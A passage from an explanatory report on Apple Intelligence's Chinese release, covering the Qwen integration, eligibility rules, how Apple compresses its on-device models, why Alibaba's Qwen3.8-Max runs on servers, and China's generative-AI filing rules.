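| Turning the prompt off | Possible, except with Siri AI | Unknown |
| Creating text from a description | Compose with ChatGPT | Compose with Qwen |
| Continuing in the supplier's app | Probably possible through the saved history (inferred) | Possible by tapping the Qwen logo |
| Switching it off | "Use ChatGPT" switch in the Siri settings; "Use Extension" with Siri AI | Location of the switch unconfirmed |

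The most important difference is that users in China have to sign in to Qwen, and so identify themselves in some form, before asking their first question. Somebody in Canada can ask ChatGPT a question through Siri without OpenAI receiving anything tied to their Apple Account, and can decide later whether to create a ChatGPT account. Hide My Email reduces how much users in China reveal to Qwen, but they still need an account.

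Siri AI has also changed how Siri hands requests to ChatGPT. The older Siri can suggest ChatGPT, and the user accepts or declines. With Siri AI, the user has to ask for ChatGPT explicitly before Siri sends it a prompt, photo or file, and the confirmation can't be switched off. The Chinese beta resembles the older arrangement, as expected, because it doesn't include Siri AI. If Apple later brings Siri AI to China under the same rules, Chinese users may have to ask for Qwen by name instead of waiting for Siri to suggest it.

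### The guide that Apple withdrew

Apple's most detailed public description of the Qwen integration before the beta was the Mac guide of August 2026. Reuters spotted it on Apple's Chinese support site on 8 August, and Apple had removed it by the next day, according to MacRumors. The guide required macOS 26.6 or later and a Qwen account, and it barred Alibaba from training its models on what users submit. 每日经济新闻 quoted the eligibility rule, under which Qwen was available in any one of three cases:

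1. The user is in mainland China and has an Apple Account whose country or region is mainland China.
2. The user is in mainland China and has not signed in to an Apple Account.
3. The user bought the Mac in mainland China.

ifanr listed the same three cases as alternatives. A day later, however, 每日经济新闻 summarised them as conditions that a user had to meet together: a mainland Mac, a mainland account and a location in mainland China. The earlier version is much more likely to be right, because it reproduces Apple's wording and a second outlet agrees with it. The difference matters in practice. Under the summary, a Mac bought in Shanghai would lose Qwen whenever its owner went abroad, whereas Apple's wording lets it keep Qwen anywhere.

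The iPhone beta appears to follow the rule in the guide. The three cases 爱范儿 gave for the iPhone in October match the three for the Mac. 徐's account of who could use the beta includes the first and third but leaves out the second, people with no Apple Account, probably because there are few of them. They would presumably need a Qwen account, since Sign in with Apple requires an Apple Account.

The rules are least clear for travellers. Two of the three cases depend on being in mainland China, but 爱范儿 also reports that a phone on the Chinese version stays on it after its owner leaves the country. Taken literally, this means that an iPhone bought in Singapore could switch to the Chinese version in Shanghai, because its owner has a Chinese Apple Account, and then keep that version back in Singapore. Apple may intend this, or 爱范儿 may have meant only phones bought in China. A traveller with such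 a phone would have to test which version it uses after leaving.

Before the launch, Apple used the same factors to block access to Apple Intelligence. According to a February reply in *appleintelligence怎么哪里打开* (天运288, 2026), a thread on Apple's Chinese support forum, Apple Intelligence did not work on devices bought in mainland China, or on devices bought elsewhere if the user was in mainland China with a mainland account. Apple seems to have kept its test for who counts as a Chinese user but changed what those users get.

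Apple's reason for withdrawing the guide is uncertain. TechNode's *Apple says mainland China has not launched Qwen integration* (2026) reported that Apple's customer service told Chinese media it had received no notice of a launch. The tech analyst Liu Dingding suggested to the Global Times that technical adjustments tied to the regulatory process might still be pending. The simplest explanation is that somebody published the page too early, since the approval Apple received in July covered only the iPhone. After the guide was removed, 每日经济新闻 found that the page again showed instructions for using ChatGPT, which supports 王智远's view that ChatGPT and Qwen share one place in Apple's system.

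The guide is still useful evidence because Apple wrote it and it largely matches what testers found on the iPhone three months later. The sign-in options appear to differ. Reports on the guide mention only a Qwen account, while iPhone users can also choose Sign in with Apple. Apple may have added that option later, or the reports may have left it out.

### What still works with Qwen off

Most of the Chinese release never uses Qwen and should still work if a user leaves Qwen off. According to Apple's description, this includes the features that run on Apple's own models, such as Live Translation, rewriting and summaries, as well as Siri's commands and simple answers.

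The user loses Compose with Qwen, the "Ask" button in Visual Intelligence and Siri's answers to harder questions. The user probably also loses answers to questions about photos and documents, if Qwen is the model that reads them. "Translate" and "Search" should remain, since neither appears to use Qwen.

This division is based on Apple's account of which features use Qwen, and a systematic test with the integration off would be better evidence. Based on the Jiuzhaigou test, Siri will probably leave some questions unanswered for users who never enable Qwen.

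Turning Qwen off may not stop Siri from suggesting it. Outside China, Siri without Siri AI can suggest ChatGPT even to people who have turned ChatGPT off. To stop the suggestions, they also have to turn off a setting called Setup Prompts. They can also block the ChatGPT extension in Screen Time, the settings that parents use to limit a child's phone. If Apple has kept these controls in China, a user who wants to avoid Qwen entirely will probably need to use more than one of them.

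## How do Apple's models run on the phone?

Apple fits a language model on a phone by keeping it to about 3 billion parameters and storing most of them in 2 bits each. The model then takes up about 0.75 gigabytes of memory, instead of the 6 gigabytes it would need at 16 bits per parameter.

Apple has published this design only for its global models. Reuters reported in August that Apple had trained a separate model for China, but Apple has never described that model. It probably uses the same methods, because iPhones in China have the same memory limits, but the exact figures may differ.

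### Two bits per parameter

Memory use falls in proportion to the number of bits, while the number of values that a parameter can take falls much faster:

| Bits per parameter | Possible values | Memory for 3 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 65,536 | 6 GB |
| 8 | 256 | 3 GB |
| 4 | 16 | 1.5 GB |
| 2 | 4 | 0.75 GB |

*Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models* (2025), Apple's technical report, describes an on-device model that stores most of its parameters at 2 bits each. Storing all of them at 2 bits would take 0.75 gigabytes, but the real total is a little higher because Apple stores the embedding table, which turns pieces of words into numbers, at 4 bits. If that table held a tenth of the parameters, the total would be about 0.83 gigabytes. The phone also needs memory for the text it is working on and for the part of the model that handles images.

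Rounding a finished model to four values per parameter would badly damage it. Apple uses quantization-aware training instead, which means that the model trains with the rounding already in place, so its parameters adjust to one another's errors. During training, each parameter W (engineers also call parameters weights) gives way to a rounded version:

rounded W = s × (clamp(round(W/s + z), q_min, q_max) − z)

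Here, s sets the spacing between the permitted values, z shifts them up or down, and "clamp" moves anything outside the range to the nearest end. Apple found that training went more smoothly with the four levels −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5 than with −2, −1, 0 and 1. With the first set and an s of 0.04, the permitted values are −0.06, −0.02, 0.02 and 0.06. A weight of 0.013 becomes 0.02, and an unusually large weight of 0.3 becomes 0.06.

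That large weight loses most of its size, but stretching the four values to reach 0.3 would be worse. They would then be −0.3, −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3, and all the ordinary weights between −0.05 and 0.05 would become −0.1 or 0.1. Apple therefore has the model learn the width of the range during training.

Rounding also interferes with training, which adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the model's error. A tiny change to a weight usually leaves its rounded value unchanged, so the error stays the same and the calculation gives no direction for the adjustment. Apple uses a standard method, the straight-through estimator, which calculates the adjustment as though the rounding step weren't there.

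The compression lowers accuracy by a few points. According to *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models*, the model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many school and university subjects, fell from 67.8 to 64.4. On IFEval, which checks whether a model follows explicit instructions, it fell from 85.1 to 82.3. Apple's shorter web article on the same models, Apple (2025), reports a 1.5% improvement on MMLU after compression. The technical report is more likely to be right, since it gives both scores and Apple later updated the article's figures to match it. The sentence about an improvement may be left over from an earlier version.

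Apple also compared its model with small versions of Qwen. On the MMLU benchmark, it scored slightly above Qwen-2.5-3B (67.85 against 66.37) and well below the larger Qwen-3-4B (75.10). Apple's score matches its model's score before compression, so the compressed model that runs on phones would score slightly below Qwen-2.5-3B if Qwen were left uncompressed. Apple's small model was therefore ordinary for its size in 2025, and Apple's main achievement with it was fitting that quality into so little memory.

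### A shorter memory of the text

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Before the model chooses the next token, each of its layers compares the current position with the earlier text. Each layer uses two lists of numbers for every earlier token: a key, which helps to find the relevant tokens, and a value, which holds the information to take from them. The key-value cache stores these lists so that the phone doesn't have to compute them again for each new token. The cache grows with the length of the text, so a long email thread takes more memory than a one-line message.

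Apple divides the model's layers into two blocks in a ratio of 5 to 3. The layers in the larger block produce keys and values, and the layers in the smaller block reuse them, which makes the cache 37.5% smaller. Apple also stores the cache at 8-bit precision. If the cache would otherwise use 16 bits, the two changes together reduce it to about 31% of its original size (0.625 × 0.5).

Sharing the cache also saves time, because the phone can skip the smaller block while it processes the user's text, before it writes anything. According to *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models*, this cuts the wait for the first token by about 37.5%.

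The model also takes in pictures, which a separate image encoder with 300 million parameters turns into tokens. A picture becomes 144 tokens, or only nine when a rough impression is enough. If a picture is full of small text, the phone can cut it into four tiles and add an overview, for a total of 720 tokens. Apple gives the example of pointing the camera at a flyer and getting a calendar event with the right date and place.

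### Adapters for individual features

Apple keeps one base language model on the phone instead of a separate model for every feature. It adds adapters, small sets of extra parameters that specialise the model for a task such as summarising. The base model's own parameters don't change.

The method is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. Suppose one layer's parameters form a table of 2,000 by 2,000 numbers, 4 million in total. An adapter stores two thin tables, 2,000 by 32 and 32 by 2,000, rather than a changed copy of the full table, and the phone adds their product to the original. The two thin tables hold 128,000 numbers, about 3% as many as the full table. The table size is only an example, but Apple's toolkit for outside developers does use a width of 32. Apple also trains adapters to recover some of the accuracy lost in compression.

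An adapter trained with Apple's toolkit works with only one version of the base model, so developers have to train it again whenever Apple releases a new version. The same is probably true of Apple's own adapters. If Chinese iPhones have a different base model, Apple would have to train and test a second set of adapters for features that look identical to the user. It would have to repeat this work for each new version of the Chinese model, which could delay new features in China even after regulators have approved them.

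Adapters can't supply much knowledge that the base model lacks. Apple writes that its 3-billion-parameter model is good at summarising, refining text, picking out names and other details, and short dialogue, but is "not designed to be a chatbot for general world knowledge." That limit closely matches the division of work in the Chinese release. A summary depends mainly on the text the model is given, whereas an itinerary for Jiuzhaigou requires facts about buses, opening times and distances.

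### The 2026 models and sparse activation

In June 2026 Apple published an overview of its third generation of models. Until then, all devices had the same on-device model, according to an answer on Apple's developer forum. AFM 3 Core continues the design above. It has 3 billion parameters and is dense, meaning it uses all of them for every token. AFM 3 Core Advanced has 20 billion parameters but activates only 1 to 4 billion at a time, depending on the request.

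Apple hasn't said how many bits it uses per parameter in this generation, but even at 2 bits each, 20 billion parameters would take up 5 gigabytes, a large share of a phone's working memory. AFM 3 Core Advanced therefore stays in flash memory, the much larger and slower storage that also holds photos and apps. Only the parameters that a request needs move into working memory.

Most of the model consists of "experts", groups of parameters that the phone can load separately. A request goes through these steps:

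1. A small dense part of the model processes the prompt and selects a set of experts for it.
2. The phone copies those experts from flash into working memory.
3. The selected experts join a large group of shared experts, which are active for every request. Together they form an ordinary dense model.
4. This model writes the answer. From time to time during a longer answer, the selection step runs again and the phone exchanges some experts.

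Large server models with experts usually select new experts for every token, but a phone's flash memory is too slow to load them that often. If a selection requires 1 gigabyte of data and the phone can read 2 gigabytes per second, loading it once takes half a second, which a user would barely mind. Loading a new gigabyte for each of 130 tokens, roughly a hundred English words, would add more than a minute. The shared experts reduce the delay further because they stay in memory.

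The technique comes from research at Apple. Hou, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Instruction-Following Pruning for Large Language Models*, applied it to the feed-forward blocks of a language model, which they describe with this formula:

output = (σ(X·W₁) ⊙ m) · W₂

X is the input to the block, W₁ and W₂ are two tables of parameters, σ is a fixed mathematical function, and m is a list of ones and zeros, each of which multiplies one intermediate result. For each zero in m, one column of W₁ and one row of W₂ don't affect the output, so the device can leave them out. A predictor built on a small language model with 302 million parameters scores every position in m based on the prompt, and only a fixed number of the highest-scoring positions stay active.

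The researchers trained the predictor and the main model together. They cut ordinary text into chunks and used each chunk to select the parameters for predicting the next chunk, so the predictor learned which parameters suit which kind of text. They then continued training on several million examples of instructions and answers.

The tests covered models with 6, 9 and 12 billion parameters, each cut down to 3 billion active ones. The cut-down 9-billion-parameter model beat a conventional 3-billion-parameter model by about 8 points on coding and 5 on mathematics, and came close to the full 9-billion-parameter model. The conventional model had trained on more text (9 trillion tokens against 5 trillion), so the advantage can't come from extra training text. Selecting and loading the parameters added less than 0.1 seconds per example.

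Prompts that required similar skills also led to similar selections, and using one selection for a whole task still worked well. This suits a phone, where the same few tasks come up every day. But AFM 3 Core Advanced is larger than any model in the experiments, and it changes its selection partway through an answer, while Hou and colleagues kept theirs fixed. So their results are good evidence for the principle, but weaker evidence for the quality of Apple's product.

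Experts can also be run from flash without Apple's private tools. *Paging the Experts* (2026) describes Routide, a system that does this on an iPhone with a publicly available model.

### Which iPhones can run the larger model

AFM 3 Core Advanced needs 12 gigabytes of working memory, while Apple Intelligence as a whole needs 8. In June, the only iPhones that could run it were the iPhone Air, the iPhone 17 Pro and the 17 Pro Max, according to MacRumors' *Apple's Most Powerful On-Device AI Now Requires iPhone 17 Pro* (2026). The standard iPhone 17 has only 8 gigabytes. Apple released more phones in autumn 2026, and those with enough memory can probably run it too.

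Owners of the excluded phones miss less than the difference in model size suggests, because Apple has linked the larger model to only two improvements: more expressive Siri voices and more accurate dictation (MacRumors, *iPhone 17's 8GB Limit Costs It These Two Siri AI Features*, 2026).

The Chinese release probably doesn't use AFM 3 Core Advanced. Apple tied that model's arrival to Siri AI, which China doesn't have yet. The Chinese features also run on the iPhone 15 Pro, which doesn't meet the 12-gigabyte requirement, so they must work with a smaller model. In August 爱范儿 suggested that a similar sparse design would suit a Chinese model, because it would let Apple improve the model's Chinese without using much more memory or power. Apple may plan this for later phones, but a release that includes the iPhone 15 Pro can't depend on it.

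### How Apple tested the new models

In Apple's main test, human graders on its own staff compared answers from the new and old models side by side, judging how well they followed instructions, how truthful they were and how well they presented the material. For text, the graders preferred AFM 3 Core on 45.6% of prompts and its 2025 predecessor on 23.3%. They presumably had no preference on the remaining 31.1%.

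Apple reports that graders chose AFM 3 Core more than 61% of the time on questions about images, excluding cases where they had no preference. The text result, calculated the same way, is about 66%, so the model improved slightly more on text than on images.

The tests of AFM 3 Core Advanced covered speech, and the model ran with 1 billion parameters active. Graders rated its voice at 4.15 on a five-point scale, against 3.87 for Apple's existing speech system. For conversational text, such as a message read aloud, the new model scored 4.24 and the existing system 3.82. In dictation, graders preferred the new model 44.7% of the time and the existing system 17.6%.

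These results are decent evidence that the new models are better than Apple's old ones. They are little evidence of how the models compare with anyone else's, because Apple tested them only against its own earlier systems. Apple also employed the graders and chose the prompts, and it did not say how many prompts it used. *Large-Model AI for Apple Devices*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, lists AFM 3 Core Advanced's benchmark performance as undisclosed. In June Apple promised to publish updated evaluations and benchmarks in a technical report later that summer.

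The results are an even weaker guide to the phones in China. Apple's text evaluation grouped Chinese with seven other languages, its image evaluation was in English, and neither covered a model made specifically for China. The biggest improvement was in AFM 3 Cloud, which runs on Apple's servers and doesn't appear to be part of the Chinese release. Graders preferred it to its predecessor by 64.7% to 8.7%.

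### The separate model for China

The only direct evidence that Apple made a different model for China is still the Reuters report of 14 August, which cites three unnamed sources. The report, which AsiaOne carried as *Apple trains its own AI model for China market with Alibaba's support* (2026), describes the model as a change of strategy, since Apple had previously leaned towards using its Chinese partners' models.

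The sources said that Alibaba had supported the training. 爱范儿 suggested that this might have meant preparing Chinese text, providing computers for training, adding local knowledge, testing the model or working on its safety. It compared the arrangement with Apple's work with Google on AFM 3, in which Apple decides on the design and Google contributes technology and computing power. The comparison is plausible, but neither Apple nor Alibaba has confirmed it.

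Reuters did not say whether Apple started the training from random numbers, one of its own global models or a Qwen model. Starting from its own model would be the easiest way to keep the features working alike in every country. Starting from Qwen would give Apple strong Chinese from the outset, but the model on the phone would then be derived from Alibaba's, even if it carried Apple's name.

Apple could also have used Qwen's output without using its parameters. In distillation, a small model learns to imitate the answers of a larger one. Apple's 2025 on-device model learned partly this way, from a larger model that Apple had built for the purpose. According to *Large-Model AI for Apple Devices*, Apple distilled the AFM 3 models from Google's Gemini. In China, it could have distilled a model from Qwen. 爱范儿 speculated that a mature model may have generated training data.

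This is probably the model that runs on the phone in the iOS 27.3 beta, though that is also unconfirmed. The Reuters report doesn't specify whether the model runs on phones or on servers, and it says the model's role alongside the Chinese companies' models was unclear. But the report appeared less than three months before the beta, and its sources expected Apple Intelligence to launch in China in the coming months. In July, China's cyberspace regulator had included Apple Intelligence in a list of generative AI services that run on phones. Apple would also have had little reason to train a Chinese model and then release a different one.

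Someone with access to the model's files could settle part of this. If the number of layers, the size of the tables and the list of tokens all match those of a published Qwen model, Apple almost certainly started from Qwen. A mismatch would make that unlikely, but it wouldn't rule out distillation, which can pass on Qwen's abilities without copying its structure.

### Photo clean-up and translation without the language model

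Some tasks in Apple Intelligence can run without the general language model. Apple describes its language models as part of a larger family of generative models, and a small model built for one job is often faster and more accurate than a general one.

When a user circles a passer-by in Clean Up, for example, the phone has to identify which pixels belong to that person and then generate the background behind them. Engineers usually train a model for the first job on photos in which people have outlined objects. For the second, they usually hide part of a photo and train a model to restore it. Neither job involves writing text, which fits ifanr's description of three specialised models in Clean Up. The second job also explains the blurred patches on grass and cobblestones, since the model has to generate a fine, irregular texture that was never in the photo.

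Live Translation of speech usually takes three steps. One model turns the speech into text, another translates the text, and a third reads the translation aloud. Apple hasn't published the design of the Chinese version, but its June tests show that it already had separate systems for dictation and for speech before AFM 3 Core Advanced. Each language's download of about 2 gigabytes also suggests separate models. It is more than twice the size of the whole 3-billion-parameter language model at 2 bits, so it must contain much more than a small adapter.

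Genmoji appears to have moved from the phone to Apple's servers between generations. Apple says the current global version uses ADM 3 Cloud, its server-based image model. Bloomberg reported that China has an older version, which would make sense if Apple wanted one that doesn't need those servers.

### What testers noticed on their phones

Before using the models, users need room for a first download of about 7 gigabytes, according to the STAR Market Daily report on 新浪网. The languages for Live Translation may take additional space. It is hard to infer much about the language model from the download size, because a 3-billion-parameter model would fit whether or not it was compressed. At 2 bits per parameter, it would account for only about a tenth of the download, and the rest could be models for photos, emoji and speech.

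Photo search then needs another one or two days of indexing, so someone who installs the update in the morning may reasonably think the feature is missing or broken.

Heat was the most noticeable problem in the test by 爱范儿's APPSO channel. An iPhone 16 Pro became clearly warm at normal room temperature, especially when the tester used AI features one after another. One would expect this, because a dense model has to go through all its parameters for every token it writes. At 20 tokens per second, a phone running a 0.75-gigabyte model would read 15 gigabytes from memory every second. Battery life probably also suffers, though APPSO didn't report on it.

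The Photos app also crashed occasionally while APPSO was trying Clean Up, and the channel attributed the crashes to the unfinished software. Some of the heat may be temporary too, since APPSO published its test on the day the beta came out, when the phone may still have been indexing photos in the background. The channel tested one phone on the first beta and gave no temperatures or crash counts, so its test doesn't establish how common these problems are or whether the December release will have them.

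## Which Qwen models answer, and why do they run on servers?

Neither Apple nor Alibaba appears to have named the Qwen model that answers Apple's users. Alibaba's flagship, Qwen3.8-Max, is an obvious candidate. It would need about a hundred times the working memory of a 12-gigabyte iPhone. Some Qwen models are small enough for a phone, but nothing in the beta suggests Apple has installed one.

Alibaba's announcement, as Xinhua reported it, describes Qwen's role by ability, listing text understanding, image understanding and content generation. These could come from more than one model. 王智远 points out that answering questions in Siri, writing text and describing a camera image are quite different jobs, and suspects that Alibaba's wide range of models mattered more to Apple than benchmark scores. He counts more than 460 open Qwen models, the smallest of which are sized for phones.

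### The candidates

Alibaba (2026) announced Qwen3.8-Max on 3 August. It has 2.4 trillion parameters and accepts up to 1 million tokens at once. At launch it ranked fifth in Text Arena and second in Vision Arena, two public leaderboards that rank models by which answers people prefer.

Qwen3.8-Max can read text and images, so it could answer questions asked through Siri or the "Ask" button. *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* lists text, images and video as the model's inputs but only text as its output, so the pictures in Compose with Qwen must come from another model.

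That model is probably Tongyi Wanxiang, or Wan for short, the image generator listed on the permits for recent Chinese iPhones. Alibaba Cloud, the group's computing business, describes Wan in a product presentation as a family of visual generation models, listed separately from Qwen. Some generate images from descriptions, while others edit images or make video. Neither company has confirmed that Wan generates the images in Compose.

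It is less clear whether the flagship writes the text. Alibaba released a much smaller model, Qwen3.8-27B, within a week of the flagship. With 27 billion parameters, it needs less than a third of the flagship's computation per token, and that saving would add up if millions of iPhone owners asked everyday questions. Alibaba could also send easy questions to a small model and hard ones to a large one.

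The beta tests don't show which Qwen model answers. *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* gives the flagship's speed as 77.6 tokens per second, so it could write almost 600 tokens in the seven or eight seconds that 爱范儿 waited for the Jiuzhaigou itinerary. That is enough for a short plan if the model doesn't reason at length first, but a smaller model could also write one in that time. The itinerary lacked detail, which might mean that a smaller model wrote it or that Alibaba told a large one to keep its answers in Siri short. Asking Qwen for its version number wouldn't help much, because language models often get their own version wrong.

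### Why the flagship can't run on a phone

Qwen3.8-Max is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only a small share of its parameters for each token. The model card from the Qwen team describes 92 layers with 512 experts in each. In every layer, a token goes through these steps:

1. A small component called the router scores the 512 experts for that token.
2. The ten experts with the highest scores process the token, and so does one shared expert that is always active.
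3. The layer combines the results, usually giving more weight to experts with higher scores, and passes the total to the next layer.

The usual formula for such a layer is:

output = S(x) + g₁·E₁(x) + g₂·E₂(x) + … + g₁₀·E₁₀(x)

Here x is the list of numbers that represents the token, S is the shared expert, E₁ to E₁₀ are the ten chosen experts, and g₁ to g₁₀ are the weights from the router.

The experts hold almost all of the model's parameters. In the standard design, each expert consists of three tables, which here would have 8,192 by 2,048 numbers each, or about 50 million parameters per expert. With 512 experts in each of 92 layers, the experts would hold about 2.37 trillion of the model's 2.4 trillion parameters. The model uses 95 billion parameters, about 4%, for any one token. A model of the same size that used all its parameters would need about 25 times as much computation.

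This design saves computation but not storage, because the next token may need different experts. If the router chose at random, a text of 200 tokens would use about 98% of the experts in each layer. Real routers have preferences, but a server that answers many people at once will still need nearly all the experts, so it has to keep the whole model ready. At 4 bits per parameter, the memory needed is:

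whole model: 2.4 trillion × 4 ÷ 8 = 1.2 trillion bytes, or 1.2 terabytes

active parameters: 95 billion × 4 ÷ 8 = 47.5 billion bytes, or 47.5 gigabytes

Alibaba hasn't said how many bits it uses when it serves Apple's customers. At 16 bits, both figures would be four times as large.

Even the active parameters of Qwen3.8-Max would take up about four times the memory of a 12-gigabyte iPhone. Apple's method of loading experts from flash storage wouldn't make the model practical on a phone, because the full model would exceed the storage of most iPhones and it chooses its experts again for every token. Reading 47.5 gigabytes for each token at 2 gigabytes per second would take about 24 seconds, so a 500-token answer would take more than three hours.

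In a data centre, engineers can spread the model's parameters over many chips. One copy of the model can serve many people at the same time, so a terabyte of fast memory, which would be expensive for one user, is a reasonable expense when thousands share it.

### The expectation that Qwen would run on the iPhone

In June 2025 Alibaba released versions of its Qwen3 models for MLX, Apple's software for running AI models on its own chips. According to GuruFocus' *Alibaba and Apple team up on local AI models for China*, the models came in four levels of precision, from 4 to 16 bits, and could run locally on iPhones, iPads and Macs. GuruFocus thought the release probably prepared the way for Apple Intelligence in China. AppleInsider also took it as a sign that the launch was close and suggested the launch might come with iOS 18.6.

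Apple Intelligence didn't reach China with iOS 18.6. Qwen3's MLX release showed that the model could run on Apple devices, but it was little evidence that Apple would build it into iOS, because any developer can use MLX to run an open model on Apple hardware. BGR said at the time that the on-device models would remain Apple's, which fits Apple's later announcement much better.

The idea came up again in July 2026, when The Next Web's *Alibaba stock jumps 4% after Qwen is approved to run Apple Intelligence* reported both the approval in China and a startup's compression of a Qwen model from 54 gigabytes to under 4. The article presents the compression as separate news, introducing it with the word "Separately". But its summary says that the startup, PrismML, "compressed the model to run on an iPhone 15", which sounds as if PrismML had prepared the version for Apple Intelligence.

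The figures come from PrismML's *Announcing Bonsai 27B*. PrismML, founded by researchers from the California Institute of Technology, started from Qwen3.6-27B, an open model whose 27 billion parameters take up 54 gigabytes at 16 bits each. The smallest version of Bonsai 27B stores only a plus or minus sign for each parameter and a 16-bit scale for each group of parameters. PrismML gives an average of 1.125 bits per parameter, which implies groups of 128, since 16 ÷ 128 = 0.125. At that rate, 27 billion parameters need about 3.8 gigabytes, close to the 3.9 that PrismML reports.

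| Model | Parameters | Bits per parameter | Approximate memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple's on-device model (global version) | 3 billion | mostly 2 | 0.75 GB |
| Bonsai 27B, smallest version | 27 billion | 1.125 | 3.9 GB |
| Qwen3.6-27B, uncompressed | 27 billion | 16 | 54 GB |
| Qwen3.8-Max, if stored at 4 bits | 2.4 trillion | 4 | 1,200 GB |

PrismML presents the small version as a model for the iPhone 17 Pro, not the iPhone 15. It says a model can use only about 6 of an iPhone's 12 gigabytes of memory, including space for the model's working data.

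Compression lowered the average score across PrismML's 15 benchmarks from 85.0 to 76.1. Mathematics lost less than 4 points, while image tasks fell from 72.6 to 59.6. PrismML writes that the use of software tools "stays within a few points" of the original, but its own figures for the phone version show a drop from 80.0 to 66.0.

The model is also slow on a phone. Neurohive's *Bonsai 27B* reports about 11 tokens per second on an iPhone 17 Pro Max, so a 500-token answer takes about 45 seconds. PrismML ran its benchmarks with the model reasoning before each answer, and 2,000 tokens of reasoning would add about three minutes to the user's wait.

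*Apple eyes PrismML's on-device AI for the iPhone* (Constantin, 2026) says The Information first reported Apple's interest in PrismML. PrismML's chief executive, Babak Hassibi, then told CNBC that Apple and other companies were evaluating the technology, but that talks were very early. Apple did not comment. Gizchina's *Mark Gurman Pours Cold Water on Apple acquiring PrismML* (2026) reports that Gurman, a Bloomberg journalist, has serious doubts about any deal. Even if Apple did adopt the technology, it might use it to compress its own models.

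In the beta, Qwen appears to run on servers rather than on the phone. The STAR Market Daily report on 新浪网 says that the phone calls Qwen's cloud service, and the beta works on the iPhone 15 Pro, which has less memory than the phone PrismML names. The first download in China is about 7 gigabytes, the same as the storage that 极果 says the international version requires, and that version doesn't include Qwen. An extra 3.9-gigabyte model would probably have made the Chinese download noticeably larger.

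The storage figures are rounded, so they can't rule out a much smaller Qwen model on the phone. A tester could look for one by signing in to Qwen, switching off the network and asking for an itinerary. An answer from Qwen would show that at least one Qwen model runs on the phone. No one has published such a test.

### What users gain and lose with a server

The main gain from using Qwen is knowledge, which is the weak point of Apple's small model. But even a copy of Qwen on the phone would need the network for some answers, such as the price of a flight from Guangzhou to Shanghai tomorrow.

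Servers also suit long documents. Alibaba says that Qwen3.8-Max can take in documents of a hundred pages, which requires a lot of memory on top of the parameters. Three out of four layers use a method called linear attention, which keeps a running summary of fixed size. The other 23 layers store keys and values for every token, so the cache grows with the text. From the dimensions on the model card:

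numbers stored per token = 23 layers × 2 lists × 4 heads × 256 = 47,104

(A head is one of the parallel comparisons that a layer makes.) At 16 bits per number, this comes to about 94 kilobytes per token. If a page contains 700 tokens, a hundred-page report takes about 6.6 gigabytes, which is more than PrismML says a 12-gigabyte iPhone can give to a model and its working data combined. A full million tokens would take 94 gigabytes. A smaller model would need a smaller cache but would probably understand the report less well. Apple may also limit the size of files that users can send through Siri, which would prevent them from using the full million-token capacity.

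Alibaba can improve a server model without users having to download several gigabytes, and owners of an iPhone 15 Pro can get the same answers as owners of the newest phone. 王智远 relays a report that Alibaba is already training models with 5 to 10 trillion parameters. If one of them replaces the current model, iPhone users may notice only that the answers have changed. The answers could also get worse, for instance if Alibaba switched to a cheaper model at busy times.

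Because Qwen runs on a server, it needs a connection. A hiker without a signal can still translate a conversation if the language is already downloaded to the phone, but can't ask Qwen about the route. The server is less clearly responsible for the delay. Qwen probably spent much of its time on the Jiuzhaigou itinerary writing it, so moving the same model to slower hardware wouldn't have helped.

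Running Qwen on servers also reduces privacy. Encryption can protect a question or an attached document on its way to the server, but the server normally has to decrypt it before the model can produce an answer. This hardly matters for a question about restaurant dishes, but it may be a good reason not to use Qwen for a medical report.

PrismML, which has a commercial interest in local models, recommends that a capable model on the device handle private tasks and a server handle only the hardest ones. Apple's arrangement in China already resembles this, but its on-device model is much smaller than Bonsai 27B, so the phone has to send more questions to a server. With better model compression, phones with enough memory could answer some of those questions locally.

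## Why does China's version have two model suppliers?

Apple uses a second supplier because a phone-sized model can't answer everything, and in China that supplier is Alibaba because ChatGPT isn't allowed there. ChatGPT has the same role in other countries, so regulation explains Apple's choice of partner much better than its need for one. Regulation probably also gave Alibaba more of the work, since the Chinese release appears to lack the Apple servers that handle some of the harder requests elsewhere.

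### What Chinese law requires

The main law is the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*. China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, issued it, and it took effect on 15 August 2023. Article 2 covers anyone who uses generative AI to provide text, images, audio or video to the public in mainland China. Companies that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public are exempt.

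Under Article 2, whether the law applies depends on who receives the service. The article doesn't mention where the model runs or the provider's country, so a model stored on an iPhone in Chengdu falls under the same law as a chatbot in a data centre.

The law leads to several procedures with similar names. The table is based on a Guangzhou government guide, *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, and uses the law firm Han Kun Law (2023) as its source on algorithm suppliers.

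| Procedure | Who has to complete it |
|---|---|
| Algorithm filing (算法备案) | Companies that offer the public a service based on recommendation or generation algorithms, and the suppliers of the technology behind it |
| Model filing (大模型备案) | Providers of a generative AI service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people |
| Registration (登记) | Providers of such a service that use a model somebody else has already filed |

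A model filing starts at the provincial cyberspace office and goes up to the national regulator, and the provider must also complete a security assessment. Journalists often call the result an approval or a licence. "Filing" is the literal translation, but "approval" describes the process better, because Apple couldn't launch without it.

By 30 June 2026 the regulator had accepted 988 filings and 598 registrations, according to 网易数码 (2026), the technology channel of the Chinese company NetEase. According to the July newsletter of the law firm Merits & Tree (2026), the regulator also began an enforcement campaign in April against AI products with problems such as missing filings and weak content checks, and the first phase dealt with more than 14,000 websites, apps and other products.

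Apple's filing does not seem to stem from a separate law on AI in phones. The regulator's notice about it cites only the 2023 measures. A national safety standard, in force since 1 November 2025, adds detailed requirements for generative AI services in general, including content controls. The State Council's 2025 policy on AI mentions phones, but it encourages companies to make AI phones, according to a report by the state research institute 中国信息通信研究院 (2026).

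### Why ChatGPT could not fill the place

According to 9to5Mac's *Apple Intelligence could be about to launch in China*, ChatGPT is banned in China and the government effectively forced Apple to find a Chinese partner. BGR, citing a February 2025 Bloomberg report, wrote that Apple had to use local models on devices bought in China.

Both accounts go further than Article 2, which doesn't exclude foreign providers. In practice, foreign companies can get a filing, but perhaps only with Chinese help. Samsung received one on the same day as Apple. Merits & Tree also reports that the Chinese startup ModelBest (面壁智能) will supply its small MiniCPM models for several Samsung flagship phones, so Samsung's service may run on a Chinese model.

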